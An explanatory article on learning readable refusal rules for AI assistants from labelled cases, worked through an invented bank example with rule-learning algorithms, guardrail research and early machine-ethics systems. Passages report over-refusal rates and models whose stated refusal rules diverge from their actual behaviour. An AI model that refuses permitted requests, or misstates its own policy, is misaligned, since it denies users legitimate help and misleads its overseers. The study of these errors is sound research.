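# Learning readable refusal rules from labelled cases

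## What is a refusal rule learned from labelled cases?

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers requests in ordinary language. Its operator will want it to decline some requests, and its refusal policy specifies which ones. Parts of this policy are much the same for every assistant, but much of it depends on the operator. An airline, for example, may need rules about refunds, which general-purpose lists of harms do not include. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered to customers by mistake.

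Learning refusal rules from labelled cases is one way to set a refusal policy. People label requests one by one as "refuse" or "answer". An algorithm or a language model then searches for a short, readable, general condition that reproduces their decisions. Most of the vocabulary comes from rule learning, a branch of machine learning that is decades older than today's assistants.

### The terms, and a bank

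A *case* is a request to an assistant, with any recorded context, for which there is a decision to refuse or answer. The *label* is that decision. "Refuse" is the positive class and "answer" the negative class only because the rules describe refusals. A *predicate* is a yes-or-no statement about a case.

The following example is invented. A bank runs an assistant that must not give personal investment advice. Its compliance staff describe every request with three predicates:

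- R: the request asks for a recommendation.
- O: it concerns the user's own money.
- P: it names a product.

Three predicates allow 2³ = 8 combinations, and the staff have decided one case for each. In the table, 1 means true and 0 means false.

| R O P | Sample question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 | "Should I move my savings into the Alder Growth Fund?" | refuse |
| 1 1 0 | "What should I do with the £10,000 I have saved?" | refuse |
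| 1 0 1 | "Would you recommend the Alder Growth Fund to a first-time investor?" | refuse |
| 1 0 0 | "Which book on investing should I read?" | answer |
| 0 1 1 | "How much did my holding in the Alder Growth Fund earn last year?" | answer |
| 0 1 0 | "How much did I spend on groceries in March?" | answer |
| 0 0 1 | "What annual fee does the Alder Growth Fund charge?" | answer |
| 0 0 0 | "What is a bond?" | answer |

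The predicates have a counterpart in real regulation. The FCA's *investment advice*, a glossary entry of the British financial regulator, defines the term through "personal recommendations to a client". An older European text, *Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*, adds that such a recommendation must suit the person or rest on that person's circumstances, and must also concern a step such as buying or selling a particular instrument. The law requires both conditions, while the invented bank refuses when either O or P accompanies R. The bank is more cautious because the legal test applies to the recommendation the client receives, and a reply to the question about the £10,000 may well name a fund even though the question does not.

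A *rule* is a condition built from predicates, with the decision that follows when the condition holds. This one fits all eight cases:

refuse if (R and O) or (R and P); otherwise answer.

The *coverage* of a rule is the set of cases that satisfy its condition. "R and O" covers 111 and 110, "R and P" covers 111 and 101, and together they cover the three refusals and nothing else. *Rule Learning in a Nutshell* (Fürnkranz, 2012) calls a set of rules *complete* if it covers every positive case and *consistent* if it covers no negative case, so this pair is both. The simpler rule "refuse if R" is complete but inconsistent, since it also covers the question about the book. "Refuse if R and O and P" is consistent but incomplete, since it misses 110 and 101. *Bayes Point Rule Set Learning* (2022) calls a rule set consistent only when it meets both conditions. A person can find the fitting rule by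 eye when there are three predicates, but an algorithm has to search for it when there are more.

Unlike the bank's table, real collections of cases rarely include every combination of attributes. In Fürnkranz's textbook example, the learner sees 18 of the 24 possible combinations. Two of the five rules in his unordered rule set make no mistakes on those 18, but each gets one of the remaining six wrong. The bank's rule doesn't have to cover unseen combinations, but it still has to work for every question with the same pattern as a sample question, and the book question represents a great many requests.

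Rules that fail either condition lead to two kinds of error. *Over-refusal* is refusing a request that should have been answered, as "refuse if R" does in the case of the book. *Unsafe compliance* is answering a request that should have been refused, as "refuse if R and O and P" does in two cases.

Reducing over-refusal often increases unsafe compliance, and the reverse is also true. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The base model refused 2.0% of the safe prompts and complied with 22.0% of the unsafe ones. Adding a written policy to the prompt reduced unsafe compliance to zero but raised over-refusal to 33.2%. The paper's own system, which applies hand-written rules outside the main model, refused 14.4% of the safe prompts and complied with one unsafe prompt (0.5%). With a language model acting as judge, over-refusal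 was 5.2% and unsafe compliance was 6.0%. Another language model scored all of these answers, so the figures are estimates. Chatterji and colleagues consider unsafe compliance the more serious error, which is easy to accept for harmful instructions, but a bank might weigh the errors differently if over-refusal kept customers from finding out what a fund charges.

### Three ways to get a policy

The bank could have a compliance officer write a policy, with definitions and exceptions, and a language model apply it to each request. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models for this purpose. The developer supplies a policy along with the content to classify, and can revise the policy without retraining the model. DynaGuard also works from written policies. To train it, Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000,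 and combined these into 40,000 policies. None of the rules came from decided cases. Even when a policy is clear, a model may apply it incorrectly. The four-billion-parameter version of *AdaGuard* (2026), a newer model of the same type, reaches 71.82% accuracy on DynaGuard's benchmark.

Alternatively, the bank could train a classifier on labels. In the usual procedure, as OpenAI describes it, people curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a policy, and training finds whatever separates the two groups. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". Nobody can read its numerical weights as a rule, and changing the policy requires retraining. However, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard in accuracy.

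Asking a trained model to state its refusal rule may not produce a readable rule that matches its behaviour. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) prompted four assistants from 2024 and 2025 to describe their policies in 45 categories of harm, then tested their behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B's stated rule was to refuse without exception in 36 categories, yet its average agreement with its own stated rules was 0.245 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 0.80 but produced no testable rule for 13 categories. The audit is weaker because DeepSeek-V3.1, which sorted the stated rules into types, was also one of the four models under test, but the gaps between stated rules and behaviour are large.

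Rule induction learns from labels, as the classifier does, but it produces rules a person can read. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists 483 safety-related concepts, such as "ammunition", and uses software to mark the ten or so present in each text. An algorithm then learned rules that predict which texts a given annotator had labelled unsafe. These rules have the same form as the bank's, an "or" of several "ands", but with 483 predicates instead of three. On texts about drugs and weapons that the algorithm had not seen, the rules agreed with the labels in 71% to 91% of cases.

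That agreement can hide a lopsided rule. For one annotator, the small language model Qwen3-4B, the rules were right on 73% of the texts but caught only 47% of those that the annotator had marked unsafe. As a refusal policy, such a rule would let through more than half of what it should stop. (The labels in this study concern an assistant's answers, not the requests.)

A language model can also induce the rules. In *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), users report wrong decisions, and a model turns them into general statements, each with a recommendation to ALLOW or REFUSE. One statement permits professionals in confidential roles to share public information. The system stores the statements as prose for use by a *guardrail*, a component outside the assistant's main model that checks requests, answers or actions against a policy. The guardrail in *LiSA* is a model that reads the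 relevant statements before it decides.

Kim and colleagues also give the best reason for learning a policy instead of writing it, which is that acceptability depends on local norms and expectations that are hard to spell out before deployment. Staff may decide individual cases easily even if they could not state the bank's policy in full. Anyone can also use their decisions to check a proposed rule, whether a person or a program proposed it.

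### Where a rule can act

R, O and P describe the request, so the bank can apply its rule before the assistant starts to reply. How the system uses the result is a separate choice. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) contrasts "hard gating", in which the system returns a fixed refusal, with "soft gating", in which it adds a risk label and an explanation to the start of the request and leaves the reply to the main model. Soft gating should preserve more useful answers, but the rule then no longer determines whether the assistant refuses.

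Rules that check only requests miss answers that break the policy when the request is harmless. Suppose a customer asks what annual fee the Alder Growth Fund charges, and the assistant gives the fee but breaks the policy by adding that the fund is a good buy. To catch this, the bank needs a predicate about the answer, such as "recommends a product", and a guardrail that reads answers, as DynaGuard's models do.

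Some assistants also act by sending structured instructions, called *tool calls*, to other software. Tool calls have named fields, so a program can check them more exactly than prose. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote policies in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, and tested every proposed call against them. Agents without the guardrail made at least 33 forbidden calls, and agents with it made none. The design almost guarantees the zero, since the same policy defines a forbidden call and blocks it. A more informative finding is that the agents' task success did not change significantly when the guardrail also reported which rule they had broken.

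*Agentao* (2026), another system for controlling tool calls, has three outcomes instead of the two in the bank's rule. It can ALLOW a call, DENY it, or PROMPT for confirmation before the call goes ahead. Prompting is a simple form of *escalation*, which means passing a case to a person or a more capable reviewer instead of deciding it.

Developers can also apply a rule during training, before the assistant is in use. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes an OpenAI method in which people write yes-or-no propositions about answers, for instance that an answer contains judgmental language. Written rules then rank possible answers according to whether the prompt calls for refusal or compliance. The ranking is used to calculate the reward, the score that training pushes the model to raise. After training, the rules no longer check the model's answers, and the model may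 depart from them.

LeanGuard and the OpenAI method use policies written by people, not learned from cases. A learned rule could act at any of the same points, as long as its predicates describe what is available there.

### Why want a readable rule, and what stands in the way

One advantage of these rules is that people can inspect them. Oesterling and colleagues took 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated, learned rules for individual raters, and compared them with rules learned from experts' labels. They found that some raters had marked a conversation unsafe because the user behaved badly, although their task was to judge the assistant's response. A classifier trained on those labels would have learned the same mistake, and a reader could not have found it by looking at the classifier's weights.

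The rule is also simple to correct, at least in principle. If the bank decides that it may answer questions like the one about the £10,000, it deletes "R and O". The remaining rule, "refuse if R and P", still covers 111 and 101, so anyone can see in advance that only 110 will change from refused to answered.

A readable rule also gives a refused customer something specific to dispute. The customer who asked about first-time investors can dispute the facts, by arguing that the request sought no recommendation, or the policy, by arguing that the bank should allow such questions. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, supports such challenges by returning the rule's name and the policy sentence behind it when it blocks a call.

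All of this assumes that a person or program has already identified the right predicates in the text, a step called *grounding*. Take the message "My sister swears by the Alder Growth Fund. Thoughts?" P is clearly true. The message doesn't show whether the user's own money is at stake, and it has no word like "recommend" or "should". The decision depends entirely on R, so if the software gets R wrong, even a perfect rule gives the wrong result.

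The two classes may also overlap. Fürnkranz calls completeness and consistency unrealistic for large, noisy collections because some labels are wrong, the available predicates may be too coarse, and the classes may not be disjoint. Labellers also disagree. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label the same texts, each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. For the bank, if one more request had the pattern 100 and the label "refuse", no rule in R, O and P would fit every case.

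Finally, a readable rule may not govern the decision. A program that executes the bank's rule decides from the predicates, but a language model that merely reads the rule may decide on other grounds. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that image guardrails often recognise risky content but do not consistently change their decision when a different policy applies to the same image. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026), which proposes a competing guardrail, tested text models more directly by deleting only the rule that the content violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned step by step first. DynaGuard's eight-billion-parameter model, trained specifically to apply written policies, changed its verdict in 36%. In the remaining cases its verdict stayed "unsafe" without the rule, so a customer who appealed against that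 rule would have been disputing something the verdict did not depend on.

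## How does an algorithm turn labelled cases into rules?

The bank's rule joins two conjunctions (sets of conditions that must all hold), "R and O" and "R and P", with an "or". A conjunction can require a predicate to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, so three predicates allow 3³ = 27 conjunctions, including the empty one, which covers every case. Twenty predicates allow 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, and a rule set can combine several conjunctions. No computer can try all those combinations, so most algorithms are greedy, taking the step that looks best each time and not going back. A few search more widely and prove that they can skip most of the possibilities.

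### Sequential covering

Sequential covering is the basic greedy method. It finds one rule, a conjunction of conditions, that covers some refusals and, ideally, no answers. It then removes the cases the rule covers, finds another rule for the remaining refusals, and repeats until none are left.

To build a conjunction, the algorithm starts with the empty one and keeps adding conditions until the rule covers no answers. It needs a way to compare the conditions it could add. A common measure comes from FOIL, a 1990 program for inductive logic programming, the branch of rule learning that deals with relations between objects. Suppose the rule covers p₀ refusals and n₀ answers before the addition, and p₁ refusals and n₁ answers after it. Then

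gain = p₁ × [log₂(p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀ / (p₀ + n₀))].

The part in brackets measures how far the share of refusals has risen. Multiplying by p₁ favours conditions that keep many refusals. At the start, the empty rule covers all eight of the bank's cases, three refusals and five answers.

| First condition | Refusals covered | Answers covered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| O | 2 | 2 | 0.83 |
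| P | 2 | 2 | 0.83 |
| not O | 1 | 3 | −0.58 |
| not P | 1 | 3 | −0.58 |
| not R | 0 | 4 | no refusals left |

R raises the share of refusals from 3/8 to 3/4. The share doubles, so the bracket equals 1 and the gain is 3 × 1 = 3.0. O raises the share only to 1/2, for a gain of 2 × 0.415, or about 0.83, so the algorithm picks R.

"Refuse if R" still covers the question about the book, so the algorithm adds another condition. O and P tie, because each would leave two refusals and no answers. If the algorithm takes O, the first rule is "R and O". The algorithm then removes the cases this rule covers, 111 and 110, which leaves one refusal (101) and five answers. R again has the highest gain (1.58, against 1.0 for P), and adding P then excludes the book question. The second rule is "R and P". No refusals remain, so the algorithm stops. If it had taken P first, it would have found the same two rules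 in the opposite order.

Greedy choices do not always work this well. Suppose the bank refused requests when exactly one of O and P was true. Four of the eight cases would be refusals. Each condition on its own would cover two refusals and two answers, for a gain of zero, so the algorithm would have no basis for choosing its first condition. If it happened to choose R and then O, its first rule would be "R and O and not P", which covers one case, although the shorter "O and not P" covers two.

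### AQ, CN2 and RIPPER

One remedy is beam search, which keeps several candidate conjunctions at each step. In the example above, a beam that held all six single conditions would reach "O and not P" at the next step. Clark and Niblett's *The CN2 Induction Algorithm* (1989) describes two algorithms that search this way, Michalski's AQ from 1969 and their own CN2.

AQ builds each rule around a refusal that no rule covers yet, called the seed. Suppose the seed is 111. AQ picks a similar case that was answered, such as 011, and looks for conditions that separate the two. They differ only in R, so AQ adds R to the rule. R alone still covers 100, the answered book question, which differs from the seed in both O and P. Adding either condition would exclude it, so AQ has two candidate rules, "R and O" and "R and P". It keeps one, and the refusal that this rule misses becomes the next seed and leads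 to the other.

This procedure depends on every label being right. AQ adds conditions until the rule covers no answers, so a single mislabelled case can make a rule longer or require an extra one. CN2 allows imperfect rules. It evaluates every possible extra condition, whether or not that condition excludes a particular case, and ranks conjunctions higher when most of their cases have the same label. It also uses a significance test to check whether a conjunction this successful could easily have arisen by chance.

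The test compares the labels a conjunction covers with those it would cover if it picked the same number of cases at random. "R and O" covers two refusals and no answers. Two random cases from the bank's table would contain 0.75 refusals on average. The test statistic is twice the sum of f ln(f/e) over the labels, where f is the observed count and e the expected one, so here it is 2 × 2 × ln(2/0.75), or about 3.92. That just passes the 95% threshold of 3.84 and fails the 99% threshold of 6.63. Once CN2 has removed those two cases, "R and P" covers only one, and its statistic is at most 3.58. At the 95% setting, then, CN2 would learn "R and O" and stop. Its default, the most common label, would apply to everything else, and the customer asking about first-time investors would get a recommendation. (The thresholds rely on an approximation that is crude for counts this small.)

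With ten requests of each kind instead of one, CN2 would recover the whole policy even at the 99% setting, but in a different form:

if not R, answer; else if O, refuse; else if P, refuse; otherwise answer.

This is an ordered rule list, in which the first matching rule decides. It is short, but its rules make sense only in order. On its own, "if O, refuse" would lead to refusing the customer who asked how much a holding had earned. Clark and Niblett acknowledge that this makes the list harder to read. Unordered rules instead need a way to resolve conflicts when two rules match the same case but give different decisions.

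In tests on medical records, Clark and Niblett found that tolerating some training errors made the rules much shorter but no less accurate. On 148 lymphography cases, their version of AQ used 76 conditions and classified 76% of new patients correctly, while CN2 at the 99% setting used 12 conditions and classified 82% correctly. On breast cancer recurrence, AQ used 208 conditions, fitted the training data perfectly and scored 72% on new patients, while CN2 used 4 conditions and scored 71%. Always predicting the more common outcome also scored 71%, so AQ's 208 conditions improved accuracy by only one percentage point.

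An algorithm can avoid overfitted rules, which match accidents of the training data, by stopping early or by letting rules grow too long and then pruning them. Fürnkranz points out that early versions of the second approach wasted time because they learned a complete set of overfitted rules before discarding many of them. IREP, a faster algorithm, prunes each rule as soon as it has grown it. Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, developed RIPPER from IREP, and RIPPER became a standard rule learner.

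RIPPER splits the remaining cases at random. It grows a rule on two thirds of them, using FOIL's gain, then tries deleting conditions from the end of the rule to see whether it does better on the other third. The pruning measure can change the resulting rule. For example, suppose the cases are the bank's eight plus a second refusal with the pattern 101, and the choice is whether to shorten "R and O" to "R". IREP counts the refusals the rule covers plus the answers it doesn't cover, as a share of all the cases. That gives 7/9 for "R and O" and 8/9 for "R", so IREP deletes O, and the shortened rule refuses the book question. RIPPER uses (p − n)/(p + n), where p and n are the refusals and answers covered. "R and O" scores 1 and "R" scores 0.6, so RIPPER keeps O.

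This flaw had shown up when Cohen gave IREP error-free examples of the concept "(a and b) or (a and c) or (a and d and e)", which has much the same shape as the bank's rule. IREP's error stayed at 9.5% whether it had 100 examples or 100,000. With the new pruning measure and a different stopping condition, the algorithm learned the concept. It now stops adding rules when the description length, the number of bits needed to write down the rules and their exceptions, has risen 64 bits above its lowest point. As a final step, RIPPER goes back over the finished rules and tries to improve them.

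RIPPER matched or beat C4.5rules, the leading rule learner of the time, on 22 of 37 benchmark problems. Its greater advantage was speed on noisy data. On an artificial problem with 500,000 cases, a fifth of them mislabelled, IREP took about seven minutes, while Cohen estimated that C4.5rules would take 79 years. RIPPER's running time also grows almost in proportion to the number of cases.

### Finding the best list and proving it

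A greedy algorithm gives no indication of how much better another rule set might have been. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced CORELS, which finds a list with the lowest possible score on the training cases and proves that no other list scores lower. The score is

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

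The person running the algorithm chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. The default at the end does not count as a rule. At λ = 0.05, a rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 5% of the cases.

| Rule list | Errors in 8 cases | Rules | Score at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse if R and O; refuse if R and P; otherwise answer | 0 | 2 | 0.10 |
| refuse if R; otherwise answer | 1 | 1 | 0.175 |
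| refuse if R and O; otherwise answer | 1 | 1 | 0.175 |
| answer everything | 3 | 0 | 0.375 |

The two-rule list has the best score. A one-rule list would beat it if λ were above 0.125, the weight of one case in eight. The two lists in the middle of the table tie because the score treats their errors as equal, although the first makes an over-refusal and the second an unsafe compliance. Angelino and colleagues say that CORELS could weight the classes differently, but their version does not.

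CORELS uses bounds to prove its result without scoring most of the possible lists. It builds each list from the top down, and the first rule that matches a case decides it, so later rules cannot correct an earlier rule's mistakes. Each added rule also raises the score by λ. The errors and length of an unfinished list therefore set a minimum score for all of its extensions.

Suppose the search has already found the two-rule list that scores 0.10. A list that begins with "refuse if R" has made one error with one rule, so it and all its extensions score at least 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.175, and CORELS can discard them together. A list that begins with "refuse if R and O" has made no errors, so its score so far is 0.05, but a second rule would raise it to at least 0.10, which is no improvement. The same is true of every list with two or more rules, because length alone adds at least 0.10. A better list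 would therefore need one rule and no errors. None of the 26 non-empty conjunctions achieves this, so the two-rule list is optimal. An exhaustive search would also have had to score 650 ordered pairs and many longer lists.

Two other bounds matter at larger sizes. When lists contain the same conditions in different orders, CORELS keeps only the most promising order. It also discards any rule that covers, or correctly classifies, less than a share λ of the cases. With 1,000 cases and λ = 0.01, every rule must correctly classify at least ten cases. This speeds up the search, but it also means that a refusal policy cannot have a separate rule for a rare and serious kind of request if only five of the 1,000 cases involve it.

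Rare refusals cause a related problem even without the bound. Angelino and colleagues tried to predict which of 325,800 people stopped by New York police would be carrying a weapon. Only 3.3% were, so a list that always predicted "no" would have been 96.7% accurate. They resampled the training data to correct the imbalance and left the test data as it was. A bank whose assistant should refuse one request in fifty would need a similar correction.

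*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) notes that the order in which CORELS explores the lists affects how long it takes but not its final score, provided that it has enough time and memory. This requirement is a serious one. On data sets with hundreds of candidate conditions and thousands of cases, Angelino and colleagues usually found the best list within seconds and proved it optimal in about ten minutes. CORELS can handle more cases fairly easily, and one of their training sets had over 560,000, though only 28 candidate conditions. Adding conditions makes the search much harder. The 122 candidates from their data on reoffending can form about 211 million ordered lists of four rules. Oesterling and colleagues' 483 safety concepts would produce more than 116,000 pairs, before any filter for rare ones. When there are too many predictors, according to *Fairwashing* (2019), CORELS can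 stop at a preset limit and return a list that may not be optimal.

The proof also covers only the training cases, the permitted conditions and the chosen λ, so it does not guarantee that the list will work on new requests. Angelino and colleagues repeated the search on ten overlapping samples of the same data and got nearly identical lists, which is encouraging. With a smaller λ, the lists grew longer and varied more.

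### Rules that fit equally well

Now remove case 101, the question about first-time investors, from the bank's table. Two rules fit the remaining seven cases perfectly:

- refuse if R and O;
- refuse if (R and O) or (R and P).

The two rules differ only on the missing case, where the first leads to an answer and the second to a refusal. The seven labels give no reason to prefer either rule.

The set of all rules that fit the cases seen so far is called the *version space*. Each new label removes the rules that disagree with it. An algorithm can describe the whole set by recording only the most specific rules, which cover as little as possible beyond the known refusals, and the most general ones, which cover as much as possible without including a known answer. Here "R and O" is the most specific rule and "(R and O) or (R and P)" the most general. If every rule in the version space refuses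 a request, or every rule answers it, the algorithm can decide. If the rules disagree, the labelled cases are not enough to decide, and the bank should ask its staff to label a request of that kind. One label on a request with the pattern 101 would leave a single rule. Labelling another question like the one about the £10,000 would remove neither rule, since both already refuse it.

The greedy and optimal algorithms do not report this doubt. On the seven cases, sequential covering finds "R and O" and stops because no refusals are left. CORELS, with λ = 0.05, gives "R and O" a score of 0.05 and the longer list 0.10, so it also selects the shorter one. Both would answer the first-time investor. Favouring short rules is often sensible, but here it settles a policy question that nobody at the bank has considered.

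The size of the version space also depends on which rules the algorithm may use. If it could use only a single conjunction, "R and O" would be the only rule that fits the seven cases, and the choice would seem certain. Adding case 101 back would leave the version space empty, because no single conjunction fits all eight cases. The version space is also empty if two identical cases have opposite labels, which calls for methods designed for overlapping classes.

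When no rule fits every labelled case, the natural counterpart of a version space is the set of all rules that score nearly as well as the best one. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to compute this set exactly. *Fairwashing* describes an algorithm that produces rule lists in order of score. It finds the best list, bans one of its rules, searches again, and repeats this for each rule in turn.

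Some of these alternatives will be the same policy in different words. If the bank bans "R and O", CORELS can still refuse when "R and P" holds or when "R and O and not P" holds. This list also has two rules and no errors, and it makes the same decision as the original on all eight patterns. To learn how much is in doubt, the bank would therefore have to look for requests on which the alternatives disagree, rather than count the alternatives.

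### How many cases are enough?

The bank could avoid rival rules by labelling every pattern, but 20 predicates have 2²⁰ patterns, more than a million. A result from learning theory gives a more practical target. It does not require the rule to be exactly right, only that its error on future requests should very probably be small. Let H be the set of rules the algorithm may choose from, and |H| the number of rules in it. If the algorithm returns any rule in H that fits all m training cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ that rule will be wrong on at most a share ε of future requests, as long as

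m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

A rule is bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of requests. The chance that a given bad rule fits all m independent cases is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

For conjunctions over 20 predicates, with ε and δ both at 0.05, ln(3²⁰) is about 21.97 and ln(20) is about 3.00, and 20 times their sum is just under 500. So about 500 cases are enough to distinguish among 3.5 billion conjunctions, because the number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of |H|. An "or" of two conjunctions, the form of the bank's rule, needs about 940. If H includes every possible way of labelling the patterns, the formula gives about 14.5 million cases, many more than there are patterns. The algorithm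 can learn from a modest number of cases only because it rules out most policies in advance.

The formula depends on its assumptions, above all that future requests come from the same distribution as the training cases. The bank's eight sample questions do not meet this condition, since staff chose them to illustrate the patterns. Cases collected from complaints, like the reports of wrong decisions that LiSA learns from, do not meet it either, because people complain about some errors more than others. The distribution may also change after the assistant launches, for example if the bank adds products or if customers who have been refused learn to phrase their requests differently. The formula does not account for such changes, however many old cases the bank has.

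It also assumes that the classes are separable by a rule in H and that every label is correct. Without this, the number of cases required rises sharply. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, give a bound for decision trees that allows for training errors. Suppose a tree tests two conditions in sequence on each path and draws its tests from a list of 20. Their bound requires about 10,000 cases to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the error on new cases is no more than five percentage points above the training error. If some such tree were known to fit perfectly, the first formula would require fewer than 240. (Both are guarantees for the worst case, and a learner may need far fewer cases in practice.)

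Staff must also fix H before anyone looks at the cases. If they invent a predicate because it happens to separate the training examples, |H| no longer counts all the rules they might have chosen.

Finally, ε limits the average error over all requests. If only 2% of requests should be refused, an assistant that answers everything is wrong 2% of the time, well within the 5% limit. The bank could set ε at 0.002 to ensure that a conjunction misses no more than a tenth of those refusals, but it would then need about 12,500 cases instead of 500.

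### Where the methods stand in 2026

The older algorithms still do well. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) compared 12 interpretable learners on eight tabular data sets, including one on reoffending and one on customers who leave a telephone company. Across 4,510 runs, the strongest was SLIPPER, a greedy rule learner from 1999, followed by CORELS. CORELS proves that its rules are optimal on the training data, but this evidently did not give it an advantage on new cases. William Cohen, who created RIPPER, co-authored both SLIPPER and the new paper.

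SLIPPER replaces the covering step with *boosting*. After finding a rule, it changes the weights of the cases that the rule covers instead of deleting them, so that it fits the next rule mainly to cases that the existing rules handle badly. Each rule has a strength, and the decision depends on the total strength of the rules that match a case, plus a default. This makes the result harder to read than the bank's rule, because a person has to add up the strengths to see why the program refused a request.

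Kumar and colleagues then used a language model to search for each rule. Their system, CLIPPER, gives the model a sample of up to 100 labelled cases and prompts it to write one conjunction as a short Python function. Ordinary code tests the function on all the training cases, keeps or rejects it, and reweights the cases for the next round. After training, the rules run without the language model. The researchers also tried sequential covering in place of boosting, and a single prompt for the whole classifier. The table gives the average error, in percent, on seven of the data sets.

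| How the rules are combined | What finds each rule | 100 cases | 250 cases | 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boosting | language model | 24.8 | 23.2 | 22.2 |
| sequential covering | language model | 24.4 | 23.0 | 22.4 |
| all rules in one prompt | language model | 25.4 | 23.9 | 24.2 |
| boosting | conventional search | 26.2 | 23.9 | 21.3 |
| sequential covering | conventional search | 26.7 | 24.6 | 22.6 |

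The language model helps most when there are few cases. By 2,000 cases, the best result comes from boosting with conventional search, which does not use a language model. Asking for all the rules at once works worse than building them one by one, and the difference grows with more data. When a language model proposes the rules, sequential covering is about as accurate as boosting, so choosing a plain list of refusal conditions loses little accuracy.

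Some of the model's advantage comes from what it learned about the meanings of words before it saw the labelled cases. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of columns and categories with meaningless codes, the average error across all eight data sets rose from 22.7% to 23.8% at 250 cases. A model that has already learned what "investment advice" usually means could save the bank a good deal of labelling. It could also produce wrong rules where the bank's policy is stricter than the legal definition.

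Rules are also easier to learn from tables than from requests in ordinary language. On five collections of short texts, such as spam messages and reviews, CLIPPER's error with 750 training cases was 16.4%, against 26.0% for SLIPPER, when both could test only for the presence of words. Some of these well-known collections may have been in the model's own training data. On a newer collection, whose labels appeared after that training ended, the gap was smaller, with an error of 6.9% for CLIPPER using the full text and 8.4% for SLIPPER.

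Qiu and colleagues instead give their language model only the names and types of the columns, and it proposes simple conditions such as "age is at least 20". An algorithm then uses a small set of labelled cases to place each condition in a decision tree, after which the model may correct the decisions at the ends of the branches. Because the list of conditions is fixed before any labelled cases are used, the number of possible arrangements is finite and known, and a bound of the kind described above can apply. CLIPPER's model is given labelled cases when it writes rules, and although the prompt specifies a conjunction, the software will also run more general Python conditions, so there is no obvious |H| to put into the formula. To estimate how often such rules would be wrong, the bank would have to test them on labelled requests that were not used to write them.

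## Have ethical rules been learned from cases before?

Ethical rules have been learned from cases before, though on a small scale. Since the mid-2000s, a few researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral judgement into software, have collected decisions on individual cases and used an algorithm to generalise from them. The systems described here all use inductive logic programming (ILP), the branch of rule learning that FOIL came from. None of them decided whether to refuse a request, but the closest one judged a chatbot's answers to customers.

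### Learning with background knowledge

An ILP system takes positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, meaning facts and rules that people already accept. It looks for new rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply every positive example and none of the negative ones. The result is a logic program, a set of if-then statements that a computer can run. People usually limit the search by specifying which predicates may appear in a rule.

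Suppose the invented bank must not disclose one customer's account to another. The background facts record who holds each account and who has power of attorney for whom. A background rule adds that people may see their own accounts and those of anyone for whom they have power of attorney. From a few labelled requests, an ILP program could learn this rule:

refuse if person X asks about account A, and X may not see A.

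X and A are variables, so one rule covers every customer and account. A table with one row per request can't express this rule unless somebody adds a column for "the sender may see the account", which requires already knowing most of the rule. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) list ILP's use of relations and background knowledge among its main advantages. They also value its ability to learn from few examples, because judged moral cases are scarce.

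### MedEthEx: four cases about refusing treatment

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers on a single dilemma, whether to accept a competent adult patient's rejection of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several duties, any of which a stronger one can override, but he gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger. MedEthEx was an attempt to learn such a procedure from cases.

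An expert scores each of the two actions on three duties. Scores for avoiding harm and doing good run from −2, a serious violation, to +2. Respect for autonomy has only three values: −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a decision that the worker thinks is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is. A decision might not be fully autonomous because the patient is in pain, under pressure or poorly informed.

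In the first training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The antibiotic would almost certainly cure an infection that is otherwise likely to kill him. On these scales, accepting his decision scores −2 for harm and +2 for autonomy. The experts say to accept it. The learner therefore receives "accepting is preferable to trying again" as a positive example, and the same statement with the actions swapped as a negative one. The four training cases gave the learner eight examples in total.

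The dilemma allows 18 combinations of scores, apparently from three levels of harm, three of lost benefit and two of autonomy. Anderson and colleagues report that the principle learned from four of them covered the other 14. This means that the principle gives a verdict on each of the 14, not that independent ethicists confirmed those verdicts. Eighteen combinations are also few enough for an ethicist to decide each one directly, as the bank's staff did with their eight patterns.

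Anderson and colleagues rejected a simpler design for MedEthEx, which would have given each duty a weight and added up the scores, because they thought weights could not express how the duties interact. Dyoub and colleagues nevertheless describe MedEthEx as using weights.

### GenEth: tracing a clause to its cases

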